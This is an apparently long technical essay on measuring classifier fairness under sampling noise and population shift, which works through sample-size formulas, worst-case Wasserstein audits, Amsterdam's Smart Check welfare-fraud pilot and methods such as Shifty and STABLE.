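A measured fairness gap can change from one sample to the next even when the population stays the same. In the earlier example with normal scores, a classifier selects 24.2% of group A and 19.8% of group B. If an auditor tests n people from each group, the standard error of the gap between the two selection rates is:

√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n + p_B(1 − p_B)/n)

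With 500 people per group, the sampling error in the measured gap is 2.6 points. Lowering group B's scores by a tenth of a standard deviation widened the gap by 2.7 points, so a real mean shift of this size changes the gap about as much as sampling error does.

The four-fifths test is just as noisy. Before the shift the true ratio is 0.82, but about 43% of such samples would give a ratio below 0.8 by chance. After the shift the true ratio is 0.71, and about 16% of samples would still pass. The formula of Besse and colleagues gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 1.01 around a measured ratio of 0.82. The hiring tool in the first example failed in its second year because it picked 155 women instead of 165. The standard deviation of that count is about 10.5, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

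### How many people a test needs

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the sample an auditor should collect. For two groups of equal size it becomes:

people per group = 7.85 × (variance in A + variance in B) / (difference to detect)²

For selection rates, each variance is p(1 − p). The factor of 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. An auditor who knows the original gap exactly needs about 3,600 people per group to distinguish the shifted gap of 7.1 points from the original 4.4. If the original gap is also estimated from a sample, each sample needs about 7,400 people per group.

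The smallest mean shift that breaks the four-fifths rule in this example widens the gap by only 0.4 points. Confirming a change that small would take about 160,000 people per group, far more than most employers or lenders could test. When a classifier is close to the four-fifths threshold, a switch from passing to failing is therefore very weak evidence that the population has changed.

The shift is easier to detect than its effect on fairness. By the same formula, an auditor needs about 785 people from group B to detect a fall of 0.1 standard deviations in the group's average score, and twice as many to detect the resulting fall in its selection rate. Detecting the fall in the selection rate takes more people because the rate uses only which side of the threshold each score is on and ignores how far away it is.

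Testing for equal opportunity takes larger samples because only people with a positive outcome count. In the hiring tool's first year, the equal opportunity gap was 1.5 points, with a standard error of 4.6 points. For an income model trained on American Community Survey data, Singh and colleagues found that testing true positive rates takes about 1.6 times as many people as testing selection rates.

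Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, propose replacing the fixed tolerance with a significance test. A classifier violates demographic parity if the measured gap would be unlikely if the true gap were zero. They calculate that if a classifier rejects 90% of people overall, even a group whose members are all rejected needs at least 35 members before the test can find that the classifier disadvantages it. This is a useful warning about small groups, but a statistically significant gap can be too small to matter. With 100,000 people in each group and selection rates near 20%, a gap of half a percentage point would count as a violation.

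Singh and colleagues avoid this problem by testing whether the gap exceeds a tolerance. They suggest that an external auditor presume the model is within tolerance and look for evidence against it, while an internal auditor might presume the opposite. The choice matters most when data are scarce, because a small sample rarely provides enough evidence to reject either presumption.

Sampling noise also makes classifiers look less fair on average, as it did with the ratios in the census data. If a classifier selects exactly 20% of each of two groups, samples of 500 from each will show an average gap of two percentage points in one direction or the other. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) gives an example with real data in which the usual methods indicated substantial disparities, but an estimator that allows for sampling error led to the opposite conclusion.

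### Ten thousand samples of 1,000 people

Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, examined this noise on eight data sets, including Adult (census income data) and HELOC (applications for home equity lines of credit, which are loans secured on the borrower's house). They measured demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds for logistic regression, linear and nonlinear support vector machines, and small neural networks.

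In one scenario, the researchers drew 1,000 people, half from each group, trained a new classifier, measured its fairness, and repeated this 10,000 times. In the other, they trained a classifier once and measured its fairness on 10,000 samples of 1,000 people. Only the second scenario matches a fairness flip, in which the classifier stays fixed. The first is closer to a lender retraining its model every year.

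The HELOC groups are applicants above and below the median age. The classifier predicts who will be a bad risk, so equal opportunity here compares how often it correctly flags bad risks in each group, not how often it accepts good ones. Ehyaei and colleagues report large variability and name HELOC as an example, but they show the spread only as shaded bands on charts, without giving figures.

If a fixed classifier selects half of each group of 500, the standard error of the demographic parity gap is 3.2 points, and 95% of samples fall within 6.2 points of the true gap. Across 10,000 samples, the lowest and highest gaps would typically be about 24 points apart. Almost any classifier tested on samples of 1,000 would produce a wide band, so a wide band is not evidence of a defect in the HELOC data.

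Retraining adds more noise, even on the same data. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) measured how much the fairness of speech models varied across six random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices made in training. The paper describes this variation as larger than the sampling error from testing a finished model. For one measure of fairness across accents, it estimated that detecting a moderate difference between two training methods would take 94 runs of each, which it describes as "more than anyone will train".

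### A worst-case audit, step by step

The stress tests on Adult looked for the smallest change in the data that gave a feature a chosen mean. Ehyaei and colleagues fix the size of the change instead and look for the most damaging one:

1. Choose a distance δ.
2. Consider every distribution that someone could make by moving the features of the sampled records, as long as the root-mean-square move (the square root of the average squared distance) is at most δ. These distributions form a Wasserstein ball around the sample.
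3. Find the distribution in the ball with the largest fairness gap.
4. Report that gap, and pass the classifier only if it is within the tolerance.

The DRUNE algorithm finds the worst case without searching through all the candidate distributions. The smallest changes that widen a gap in favour of group A move rejected members of A just over the decision boundary and accepted members of B just under it. DRUNE first calculates how far each of these people is from the boundary. For a linear score, this distance is the difference between the score and the threshold, divided by the length of the weight vector. For a curved boundary, DRUNE guesses the nearest boundary point and repeatedly improves the guess.

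The second stage is a knapsack problem: choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. The weight of moving a person is their squared distance from the boundary. The value is 1 divided by their group's share of the sample, because one person changes a small group's rate by more. The limit is δ² times the number of records. DRUNE takes people in order of value per unit of weight, highest first, until it reaches the limit, and may count a fraction of the last person. It then repeats this in favour of group B and uses the larger of the two gaps.

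The example with normal scores shows how strong this search is. With two equally large groups and the score as the only feature, the gap starts at 4.4 points. The last column shows a stricter version of the ball, in which nobody may move by more than δ.

| δ (standard deviations) | Worst gap, root-mean-square move up to δ | Worst gap, every move up to δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.7 points | 4.5 points |
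| 0.01 | 10.4 points | 5.0 points |
| 0.05 | 21.7 points | 7.4 points |

The last column uses the earlier strip argument, with a strip of width δ on one side of the threshold for each group. The values in the middle column are much higher because people far from the threshold don't move, which leaves the whole budget for people near it. At δ = 0.01, that budget can move everyone on the relevant side who is within 0.1 of the threshold. Ehyaei and colleagues prove that when there are people right up to the boundary, the increase is roughly proportional to δ^(2/3) for small δ. Dividing δ by ten therefore divides the increase by only about 4.6.

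At δ = 0.01, group B's selection rate falls by 2.7 points, the same as when everyone in the group lost 0.1. But its average score falls by only 0.0013, too little for an auditor to notice. The main advantage of a worst-case audit is that it covers changes like this, which barely change the averages.

The worst-case increase in the gap is larger when one group is small. If group B were a tenth of the sample instead of half, δ = 0.01 would add 7.4 points instead of 5.9.

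### What the guarantee assumes

The theory assumes that the classifier ignores the protected attribute, that its score is smooth and keeps changing as a record crosses the boundary, and that people don't cluster at the boundary. Ehyaei and colleagues call these assumptions standard and mild. The assumptions exclude models made of decision trees, whose scores move in jumps. The researchers did not run DRUNE on the tree-based models they had used to study sampling noise.

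A more restrictive assumption is that no record can change its group or true outcome. Every distribution in the ball therefore has the same prevalence in each group as the sample, however large δ is. This excludes the population in the first example, where the hiring tool could have failed because prevalence among women fell from 40% to 36%. Ehyaei and colleagues say the assumption reflects complete trust in the recorded groups and outcomes, as in earlier work. That trust is a reason to ignore recording errors, but prevalence can change even if every record is correct.

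Under these assumptions, they prove that the worst-case figure is, with high probability, at least as large as the true gap in the sampled population. One condition is that the number of records, N, exceeds (α/δ)², where α depends on how flexible the classifiers are and how much confidence the auditor wants. As printed, the bound on the gap covers sampling error but not a later shift. To cover both, they suggest adding α/√N to δ.

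This improves on an older approach, which makes the ball large enough to contain the whole true distribution. *A Distributionally Robust Approach to Fair Classification* (2020) used such a ball to train a fair logistic regression. When there are many features, the required radius shrinks very slowly as the number of records grows. In *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (2023), Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick call this problem the curse of dimensionality and show how to avoid it. With 20 features, halving the radius takes about a million times as many records, while halving α/√N takes only four times as many.

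### The HELOC experiment

Ehyaei and colleagues tested the method on the HELOC home-equity credit data with δ = 0.01. They drew 1,000 applicants, trained a support vector machine on them, and computed the gap in the sample, the worst-case gap, and the gap in the full data set, which they treated as the true gap. Over 10,000 repetitions, the worst-case gap typically exceeded the true one. They plot the excess but do not state its average or the share of repetitions in which the method failed.

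The result is encouraging, but the theorem probably doesn't explain it. With 1,000 records and δ = 0.01, the sample is large enough only if α is below 0.32. The formula for α begins with a factor of 48, so a value that low seems unlikely.

The experiment also involves no shift, because the samples and the "truth" come from the same data. For a fixed classifier, an ordinary confidence interval can account for sampling noise. In the example with normal scores, a one-sided 95% limit adds 4.3 points to the measured gap, compared with 5.9 points for the worst case at δ = 0.01. The confidence limit also has a known error rate and doesn't require choosing δ. However, it needs test records that weren't used in training, and the HELOC experiment measured each classifier on the same 1,000 people it was trained on.

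### Choosing and interpreting the distance

The worst case may be a population that never occurs. In the example, rejected members of one group must improve slightly, accepted members of the other must get slightly worse, and everyone else must stay the same. It is hard to think of an economic change that would do this. Ehyaei and colleagues reply that the Wasserstein distance respects the geometry of the data, so nearby distributions are plausible. But as with the altered Adult records, a small change can still produce an impossible person, such as one with 0.3 referrals. A pass is therefore easier to interpret than a failure, because a failure may depend entirely on an unrealistic population.

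The choice of δ can also determine whether a classifier passes the audit. With a tolerance of ten points, the classifier in the table passes at δ = 0.001 and fails at δ = 0.01. *From Fragile to Certified* gives both values, 0.01 in its account of the HELOC experiment and 0.001 in a table of settings. The paper links δ to the sample size through α/√N and proves a limit on how much sampling error can inflate the worst case. This helps with sampling noise, but auditors cannot learn from a sample how much next year's applicants will differ from this year's.

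*Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (2023) sets the distance by measuring how far apart real data sets from different places or years are and taking the upper quartile. In census data, the distances between years were smaller than those between places, which is consistent with fairness gaps being more stable over time. The paper certifies individual fairness, which means that similar people get similar decisions, but an auditor could choose δ for group fairness in the same way. A quarter of the observed shifts would still be larger than the chosen distance.

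*Testing Group Fairness via Optimal Transport Projections* measures how far the sample is from the nearest distribution on which the classifier would be fair, rather than choosing a distance. It then tests whether chance alone could explain that distance. This helps separate bias from noise, but it doesn't predict whether the classifier will be fair in a new population.

A distance between two groups is also harder to interpret than the mean of a named feature. A court can find out whether its defendants are two years older on average than those in the original data, but it needs individual records to check whether the two groups are within a distance of 0.01. With those records, it could measure the selection rates directly. The meaning of 0.01 also depends on how the features are scaled.

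Averages can at least show when a certificate doesn't apply. Inside the ball, the overall mean of a feature can't move by more than δ, because the average move is never larger than the root-mean-square move. If the features have a standard deviation of 1, a certificate at δ = 0.01 stops applying once any average moves by more than a hundredth of a standard deviation. For age, with a standard deviation of 12 years, that is about six weeks.

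The shift of 0.1 in group B's scores is therefore well outside that ball. The ball would need a δ of 0.071 to include it, and the worst-case gap at that distance is about 26 points, although the shift itself produces a gap of only 7.1. The limits from Chen and colleagues were also loose when they ignored the direction of a change, but their formula gives 8.4 points for this shift. An auditor who can identify the likely shift would learn more by simulating it than by certifying against every shift of the same size.

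## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model, balanced in testing and skewed in use

In 2023 the city of Amsterdam used a classifier called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications its investigators should examine. City staff had tested the model for bias, corrected it and tested it again. During a three-month pilot on live applications, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women more often than men. The first test, before the correction, had found the opposite bias for both nationality and sex. The most detailed account is Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The journalists obtained the model from the city and wrote their own tests, which city staff ran on the confidential records.

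### How the model chose applications

Caseworkers normally flag about 7% of applications as suspicious. Investigators can then demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first selection, so that investigators would open fewer cases and find problems in a larger share of them. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the city also hoped to protect applicants from debt, because people who receive too much have to pay it back.

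Smart Check is an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the points from each curve, so people can see what raised a score. It used 15 features, including past benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The model flagged anyone with a risk score above 0.56, so a positive classification was unfavorable to the applicant.

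None of the features recorded sex, nationality or age. *The Fairness Handbook* by the City of Amsterdam (2022) warns that models often become biased by using such information, but Smart Check was biased without it, presumably because some of its features were correlated with these traits.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and then ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports calls this stage the pre-pilot.

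### The measure the city chose

The city aimed for an equal "false positive share", which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. With π for prevalence, here the share of applications worth investigating, it equals:

false positive share = (1 − π) × false positive rate

This is the second term in the earlier identity for the selection rate, the part that consists of mistakes. City officials chose it to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It is also easier to audit, because an auditor needs true outcomes only for the people the model flagged, whereas equal opportunity also requires outcomes for the people it did not flag.

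Lighthouse Reports gives the first four rows below for the first model. The last two follow from them by arithmetic.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (selection rate) | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone (false positive share) | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags (false discovery rate) | 33.33% | 39.60% |
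| Worth investigating (prevalence) | 59.7% | 47.0% |
| Correctly flagged, out of those worth investigating (true positive rate) | 59.2% | 44.4% |

The gap on the city's chosen measure is four points, the smallest of any measure of the model's decisions. The demographic parity gap is 18.5 points and the equal opportunity gap is 14.8. The false discovery rate gap is in the opposite direction, because flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong.

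When prevalence differs between groups, equal false positive shares don't protect innocent people equally. At the prevalences in the table, a model with equal shares would still wrongly flag an innocent non-Dutch applicant 31% more often than an innocent Dutch one. In everyday use, a council that represents benefit recipients put fraud at about 3% of applications. Almost everyone is then innocent, so dividing false positives by all applicants gives nearly the same result as dividing them by innocent applicants. The city's target therefore meant something different in data where half the cases were worth investigating than it did in everyday use.

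### Correcting the first model

In the pre-pilot, the first model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, Pulitzer Center reports.

The city responded by changing how much each past investigation counted in training. The standard formula for this kind of reweighting is:

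weight = (share of cases in the group × share of cases with the outcome) / share of cases with both

Suppose 1,000 past investigations cover 250 non-Western people, 150 of whom were worth investigating, and 750 Western people, 350 of whom were. Each non-Western person worth investigating gets a weight of 0.25 × 0.5 / 0.15, or 0.83, and each of the other non-Western people gets 1.25. Western people get 1.07 if they were worth investigating and 0.94 if they weren't. In the weighted data, half of each group is worth investigating. Lighthouse Reports says the city's weights moved in these directions but doesn't give their values.

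Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reweighting is not Harmless* that this formula implicitly pushes a model towards demographic parity, even when people use it to equalise error rates. They simulated thousands of data sets in which one group had a higher prevalence than the rest (13.5% against 10%) but made up only a fifth of the sample. Reweighting narrowed the gap in missed cases, but about three-quarters of the improvement came from missing more cases in the small group, whose miss rate rose by six points. Overall accuracy barely changed. They are mainly concerned with medicine, where a missed case can be fatal. In Amsterdam a missed case spares someone an investigation, and the people harmed are those whom the model flags more often after the correction.

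In testing, reweighting gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, as the city wanted, and did the same for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. But the model still wrongly flagged men more often, and the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and reweighting made this worse. The city later said it had not looked at whether applicants had children.

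Lighthouse Reports overstates the case when it describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed whenever prevalence differs between groups. A perfect model applied to the people in the table would flag 59.7% of non-Dutch and 47.0% of Dutch applicants. The gap in selection rates would shrink from 18.5 points to 12.7, and the gaps in false positive and false discovery rates would disappear. When prevalence differs, a model that wrongly flags some people must have a gap on at least one of the three measures.

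### Three months of live applications

Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, while *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, gives the planned dates as April to July. According to the entry, the model treats groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. That claim remained after the city's last edit in September 2025, although the entry also lists the tool as out of use.

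The model scored nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs. The table shows which group had the higher false positive share at each stage.

| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in testing | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in testing | About equal | Men |
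| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The last two rows are the relevant comparison for a fairness flip because both use the same model. Comparing the pilot with the first test mixes the effects of new data and reweighting.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the council that he had decided to stop the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the city shelved the whole project in the autumn of 2024. Applications went back to caseworkers, who by the city's own analysis also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Nobody knows whether the model was worse than they would have been that summer, because according to Lighthouse Reports it replaced them completely during the pilot. (Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, at least at the start.)

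### Could the reversals be chance?

Lighthouse Reports published the counts for each group in an online repository, but its article gives only the relative difference between women and men. Whether 22% exceeds sampling error depends on how many people the model wrongly flagged. The table assumes 800 women and 800 men and uses the usual standard error formula.

| Men wrongly flagged | Women wrongly flagged | Gap (points) | 95% margin of error (points) |
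|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.1% | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 12.2% | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 20% | 24.4% | 4.4 | 4.1 |

The gap is statistically significant only if the model wrongly flagged more than about 18% of men. That rate would be high compared with the 7% of all people flagged by the city's caseworkers, although the model did flag more people than they had. On these assumptions, the 22% gap could easily be due to chance.

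The reversal by nationality is harder to assess because the article calls the difference substantial without giving a figure. If a quarter of the applicants were non-Dutch and the model wrongly flagged 10% of them, it would have to wrongly flag about 13.5% of Dutch applicants for the difference to be statistically significant. A relative difference of less than about a third could therefore be due to sampling error.

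The first test has the same problem. The rates for non-Dutch applicants exactly fit a group of 345 people, 61 of them wrongly flagged, although they would also fit some larger groups. With 345 people, the margin of error on the non-Dutch share alone is 4.03 points, slightly more than the 3.98-point gap. The first model's gap in selection rates is far too large to be due to chance, but its gap on the city's chosen measure might be. If so, the city may have corrected partly for noise, which tends to produce a bias in the other direction on new data. This explanation is less likely for the Western and non-Western gap, which was nearly two to one.

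Several differences reversed at once, which makes chance a somewhat less likely explanation. But the eight groupings that Lighthouse Reports tested overlap heavily, so they are not eight independent pieces of evidence. Three are age cut-offs, and Dutch and Western citizenship largely cover the same people.

City officials stopped the pilot without proof of bias. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed it, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He wanted about 12 more months of testing. At the pilot's pace of roughly 530 applications a month, another year would have added about 6,400, enough to halve the margins of error in the table.

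### What differed between the tests and the pilot

The most obvious difference is that problems were much more common in the training data, where more than half of the cases were worth investigating. Caseworkers flagged about 7% of ordinary applications, and fewer than half of those investigations found anything, which agrees with the council's figure of 3%. A model calibrated to the training data would greatly overestimate how common problems are. Lighthouse Reports concludes from the many wrong flags that the threshold was too low, and says the city could easily have raised it.

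But a fall in prevalence alone would probably not have turned the bias against Dutch applicants. Suppose the city equalised false positive shares on data with the prevalences in the first table. If prevalence then fell to 3% in both groups and error rates stayed the same, the model would wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants 31% more often, bringing back the original bias. For the bias to turn against Dutch applicants with Dutch prevalence at 3%, more than 26% of non-Dutch applications would have to be worth investigating.

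Error rates probably changed, because the training cases were not a random sample of applications. Caseworkers had already flagged them as suspicious, so even the innocent people among them tended to look suspicious. Most innocent applicants in the pilot would have looked more ordinary. The change from training data to live applications was therefore not a pure prevalence shift.

The way caseworkers selected cases could also explain why the first model's bias was the opposite of theirs. If they investigated Dutch people and women on weaker grounds, fewer of those investigations would have found anything. A model trained on the results would learn that features common among non-Dutch people and men indicate more risk, even if all groups made mistakes on their forms equally often. The prevalences of 47% and 60% fit this explanation, but they also fit one from Lighthouse Reports, that staff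 may have been too quick to label non-Dutch people as worth investigating. The city acknowledged that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

Either way, the gap between groups in the training data may have been larger than the gap among live applicants. Reweighting to remove the larger gap would then overcorrect. This could explain the reversal by nationality, but it doesn't directly explain the reversal by sex, because the city did not try to correct for sex.

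Investigators may also have judged cases differently in the pilot. In the pre-pilot, they reviewed old applications and their conclusions affected nobody. In the pilot, a decision to pursue a case could delay someone's payments, and investigators could gather new evidence. Suppose the model flags 25% of both Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and investigators reject 60% of the flags in each group, so both false positive shares are 15%. If investigators in the pilot instead reject 70% of the flags on Dutch applicants and 56% of those on non-Dutch applicants, the shares become 17.5% and 14%. The Dutch share is then 25% higher than the non-Dutch share, although neither the applicants nor the model's decisions have changed.

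The applicants could have changed as well. The pre-pilot covered eleven months, and the pilot covered a single summer more than a year later, so average assets, incomes or benefit histories may have differed. Neither the city nor Lighthouse Reports has published feature averages by group, so there is no evidence that a mean shift caused the reversal between testing and use.

The city could check whether the averages of the model's 15 features shifted between testing and use. It has already released aggregate results without breaking data protection law, and these averages would be no more sensitive. Because the model mostly adds up points from separate curves, staff could also calculate how much each feature contributed to the change in a group's average score. They would need the average points from each curve, because a feature's average does not determine its average points when the curve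 is not a straight line.

Lighthouse Reports obtained results for both versions of the model on the training, pre-pilot and pilot data. If the first model also wrongly flagged more Dutch applicants in the pilot data, reweighting could not be the whole cause. The comparison would be imperfect, because live investigations followed the reweighted model's flags, and some people whom only the first model would have flagged may not have been investigated. The city also could not reproduce its original split between training and test data. When it reran the reweighted model, the results differed from its bias report by more than rounding, although the overall findings were the same.

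### When using a classifier changes the outcomes

Even with identical applicants and consistent reviewers, a classifier can become unfair simply because people act on its predictions. Alan Mishler and Niccolò Dalmasso work this out in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*. They give each person two potential outcomes, one with an intervention and one without. If d is the chance that someone receives the intervention, then:

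chance of a positive outcome = (1 − d) × chance without the intervention + d × chance with it

Introducing a classifier changes d, because it is meant to influence decisions. This causes a concept shift, which can change true and false positive rates but not selection rates.

In one of their simulations, a loan makes people more likely to become homeowners, and a classifier predicts who will become one. The classifier is useless because it relies on a random number, but it satisfies equalized odds. It predicts yes for 30.9% of people in each group, so the true and false positive rates are 30.9% in both. Lenders then start approving more loans for people in the poorer group who got a yes. If they approve all of these people, 91% become homeowners instead of 75%. The poorer group's false positive rate drops to 13.7% and its true positive rate rises to 35.2%, while the other group's rates don't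 change. The classifier now fails equalized odds by a wide margin, although the lenders' change helped the disadvantaged group.

This mechanism probably contributed little to the Amsterdam reversals. An investigation cannot change whether an application contained an error when it arrived, though it could change the recorded outcome if staff record it after the applicant has corrected the form. Over several years, Smart Check could also have changed its own inputs, an effect that Mishler and Dalmasso exclude by assuming a constant population. One of its features was whether someone had applied for or received benefits before. A person whose application failed after a flag would have a different history the next time they applied, and if this happened more often in one group, that group's average for this feature would shift. The three-month pilot was too short for much of this to happen.

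Mishler and Dalmasso recommend defining fairness by the outcome that would have occurred without the intervention. For a welfare model, the closest equivalent is whether the application was correct as submitted, and the most direct way to find out is to check some applications at random, whatever the model predicts. The city has since announced a trial that adds random checks to those prompted by suspicion in its human process, to see whether bias plays a role (City of Amsterdam, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, letter to the council, 2024).

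Random checks would avoid the selection problem in the training data, but they would find few errors for the work involved. If 3% of applications have a problem, 1,000 checks would find about 30. With 15 in each of two groups, the standard error of an equal opportunity gap could be as large as 18 percentage points. The false positive rate would be much easier to measure because it would be based on the other 970 people.

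## Remedies tested on university entrance exams and other data

Amsterdam's reweighting balanced the model on past cases but did not account for how live applications might differ. Other remedies do. An organisation can check a classifier before using it and reject it if an expected change in the population could make it unfair. For this, it must specify how the mix of groups will change, or at least a range. It can also train the classifier so that the overall selection rate hardly depends on the mix of groups, for which it need only assume that nothing but the mix will change. Or it can wait for data from the new population and reset the thresholds, which requires the new people's features and groups but not their outcomes.

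### Approval before deployment

*Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) introduces Shifty, a method for populations in which the proportions of some groups change but the distribution of people within each group stays the same. These groups can be defined by a different attribute from the one the fairness test compares. That case matters more, because a change in the share of women does not by itself alter the gap between women and men.

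Suppose a university's classifier selects half of the women and half of the men in a racial majority, but only 20% of the women and 40% of the men in a minority. If the minority makes up 10% of each sex, the selection rates are 47% for women and 49% for men. If the minority's share grows to 40%, the rates become 38% and 46%. The demographic parity gap between the sexes widens from two percentage points to eight, although the classifier has not changed.

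Shifty works in four steps:

1. Split the available data in half.
2. Train a candidate classifier on one half, with a penalty for appearing unfair after the expected shift.
3. Reweight the other half to match the new proportions, and compute an upper confidence limit on the candidate's unfairness.
4. Return the candidate if the limit is within the tolerance. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

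The split matters because training tends to favour classifiers that happen to look fair on the training records. For a selection rate, the weight in step 3 is the new share of the person's race among people of their sex, divided by the old share. In the example, minority applicants get a weight of 0.4 / 0.1 = 4 and the others get 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67. If the user can give only a range for each share, Shifty searches those ranges for the shares that produce the highest limit.

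Using a confidence limit makes the test much stricter than comparing the measured gap with the tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is ten points and the test half contains 1,000 women and 1,000 men. Giguere and colleagues compute a confidence interval for each rate and combine them in the least favourable way. If the 5% chance of error is spread evenly over both ends of both intervals, the limit without a shift is 9.1 points, and the classifier passes. With the shift, the estimated gap is eight points, still within the tolerance, but the limit is 18 points, so Shifty returns no solution. The test half would have to contain about 25,000 women and 25,000 men for this classifier to pass. Shifty can therefore return no solution for a fair classifier when there are too few data.

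### The entrance exam experiment

Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on the Adult dataset and on the records of 43,303 students at UFRGS, a university in Brazil. The UFRGS classifiers used entrance exam scores to predict whether a student's grade point average would exceed 3.0 out of 4. The fairness tests compared women with men while the racial mix changed. In the main scenario, one racial group grew from 0.6% of students to 30%, and the largest group shrank from 87.1% to 60%.

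The researchers repeatedly drew training data, trained classifiers with Shifty and with existing methods, and recorded how often each method returned a classifier that was unfair after the shift. They aimed for a failure rate of at most 5%. When they gave Shifty the new proportions, it met that target on both data sets for all five fairness measures. Fairness Constraints, a method without guarantees, often returned unfair classifiers. Fairlearn, a toolkit for fair training, and RFLearn, a method designed for covariate shift, came close to 5% in many of the UFRGS experiments but frequently exceeded it.

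Shifty's record is less impressive than it sounds because returning no solution counts as fair, so an algorithm that never returned a classifier would have a failure rate of zero. On the UFRGS data, Shifty tended to return no solution for three of the five measures (equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive equality). Predictive equality normally means equal false positive rates, but the printed formulas for it and equal opportunity appear to be swapped. The existing methods all returned classifiers for these three measures, but too often unfair ones, with failure rates above 5%.

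Giguere and colleagues attribute the missing solutions to strict tolerances, which were five to ten points for these measures. That can't be the whole explanation, because Shifty usually found a solution on Adult with a tolerance of 2.5 points. The size of the shift probably matters too. When a group grows from 0.6% to 30%, each of its members gets a weight of about 50. By the usual approximation for effective sample size, a test set of 20,000 students is then about as informative as 1,300 would be without a shift. On Adult, the researchers reduced the share of one sex from 32.4% to 15%, which shrinks the effective sample by only about 12%.

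The researchers created each shift by resampling the same records, so the students of each race kept exactly the same mix of scores, grades and sexes. This is a good way to check the mathematics, but it doesn't show what would happen if a university's racial mix really changed, for example because of a new admissions policy that also attracted students with different exam scores.

Two teams repeated the experiments and confirmed the fairness results, but they were less sure about other claims. In *[RE] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023) could compare their results only roughly with the originals, because the original paper shows its results only in charts. They could not verify that Shifty loses no accuracy when it has enough data. They also point out that Shifty and the methods it was compared with used different types of classifier and different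 training procedures, so a difference in accuracy might be unrelated to the fairness guarantee.

Agafonov, Matthijsse and colleagues (2023), in *[¬Re] A Reproducibility Case Study of "Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift"*, added a new data set and another type of classifier. According to the notes with their code, *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, Shifty never returned an unfair classifier and was about 3% less accurate than other fair methods. They did not find enough evidence that Shifty returns "no solution" less often when it has more training data. This is a more serious problem than the loss of accuracy, because the obvious response to "no solution" is to collect more data.

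### Training for a stable selection rate

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, start from the effect of the group mix on the overall selection rate. If group B makes up a share s of the population, then:

overall selection rate = rate in A + s × (rate in B − rate in A)

The overall selection rate is a straight line in s, group B's share, and its slope is the difference between the groups' selection rates. The overall rate is therefore the same for every mix of the groups only if the classifier satisfies demographic parity. In the paper's example, a classifier selects 80% of one group and 40% of the other, so the overall rate falls from 80% to 40% as the second group's share rises from zero to one. The same argument applies to equal opportunity and the overall true positive rate when s is group B's share of the people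 whose true outcome is positive.

Their training method, STABLE, sets a target for the overall rate, such as the average prediction of an ordinary classifier. It then limits the average squared distance from that target over a range of mixes, which splits into two parts:

average squared distance = gap² × variance of s + (average overall rate − target)²

Suppose a classifier selects 24% of group A and 20% of group B, the target is 25%, and every mix of the two groups is equally likely. The first part of the penalty, which comes from the gap between the groups, is 0.04² / 12, or about 0.00013. The second part, which comes from the average selection rate of 22% falling short of the target, is 0.03², or 0.0009. Most of the penalty therefore comes from selecting too few people overall.

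STABLE combines 30 logistic regressions, each trained on data reweighted to a different mix. It adds two rules, one that always predicts yes and one that always predicts no, and in most of the experiments it also includes 20 models trained on data with flipped outcomes. It then searches for the weighted average of these models that minimizes a bound on the error while staying within the limit. The resulting classifier does not use group membership to make decisions.

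With the settings used on Adult, a fairness budget of one point caps the demographic parity gap at one point and keeps the overall rate within about 0.8 points of the target, whatever the mix of groups, as long as each makes up at least 2% of the population. Sampling error adds a margin to both limits, and this margin shrinks as the data grow.

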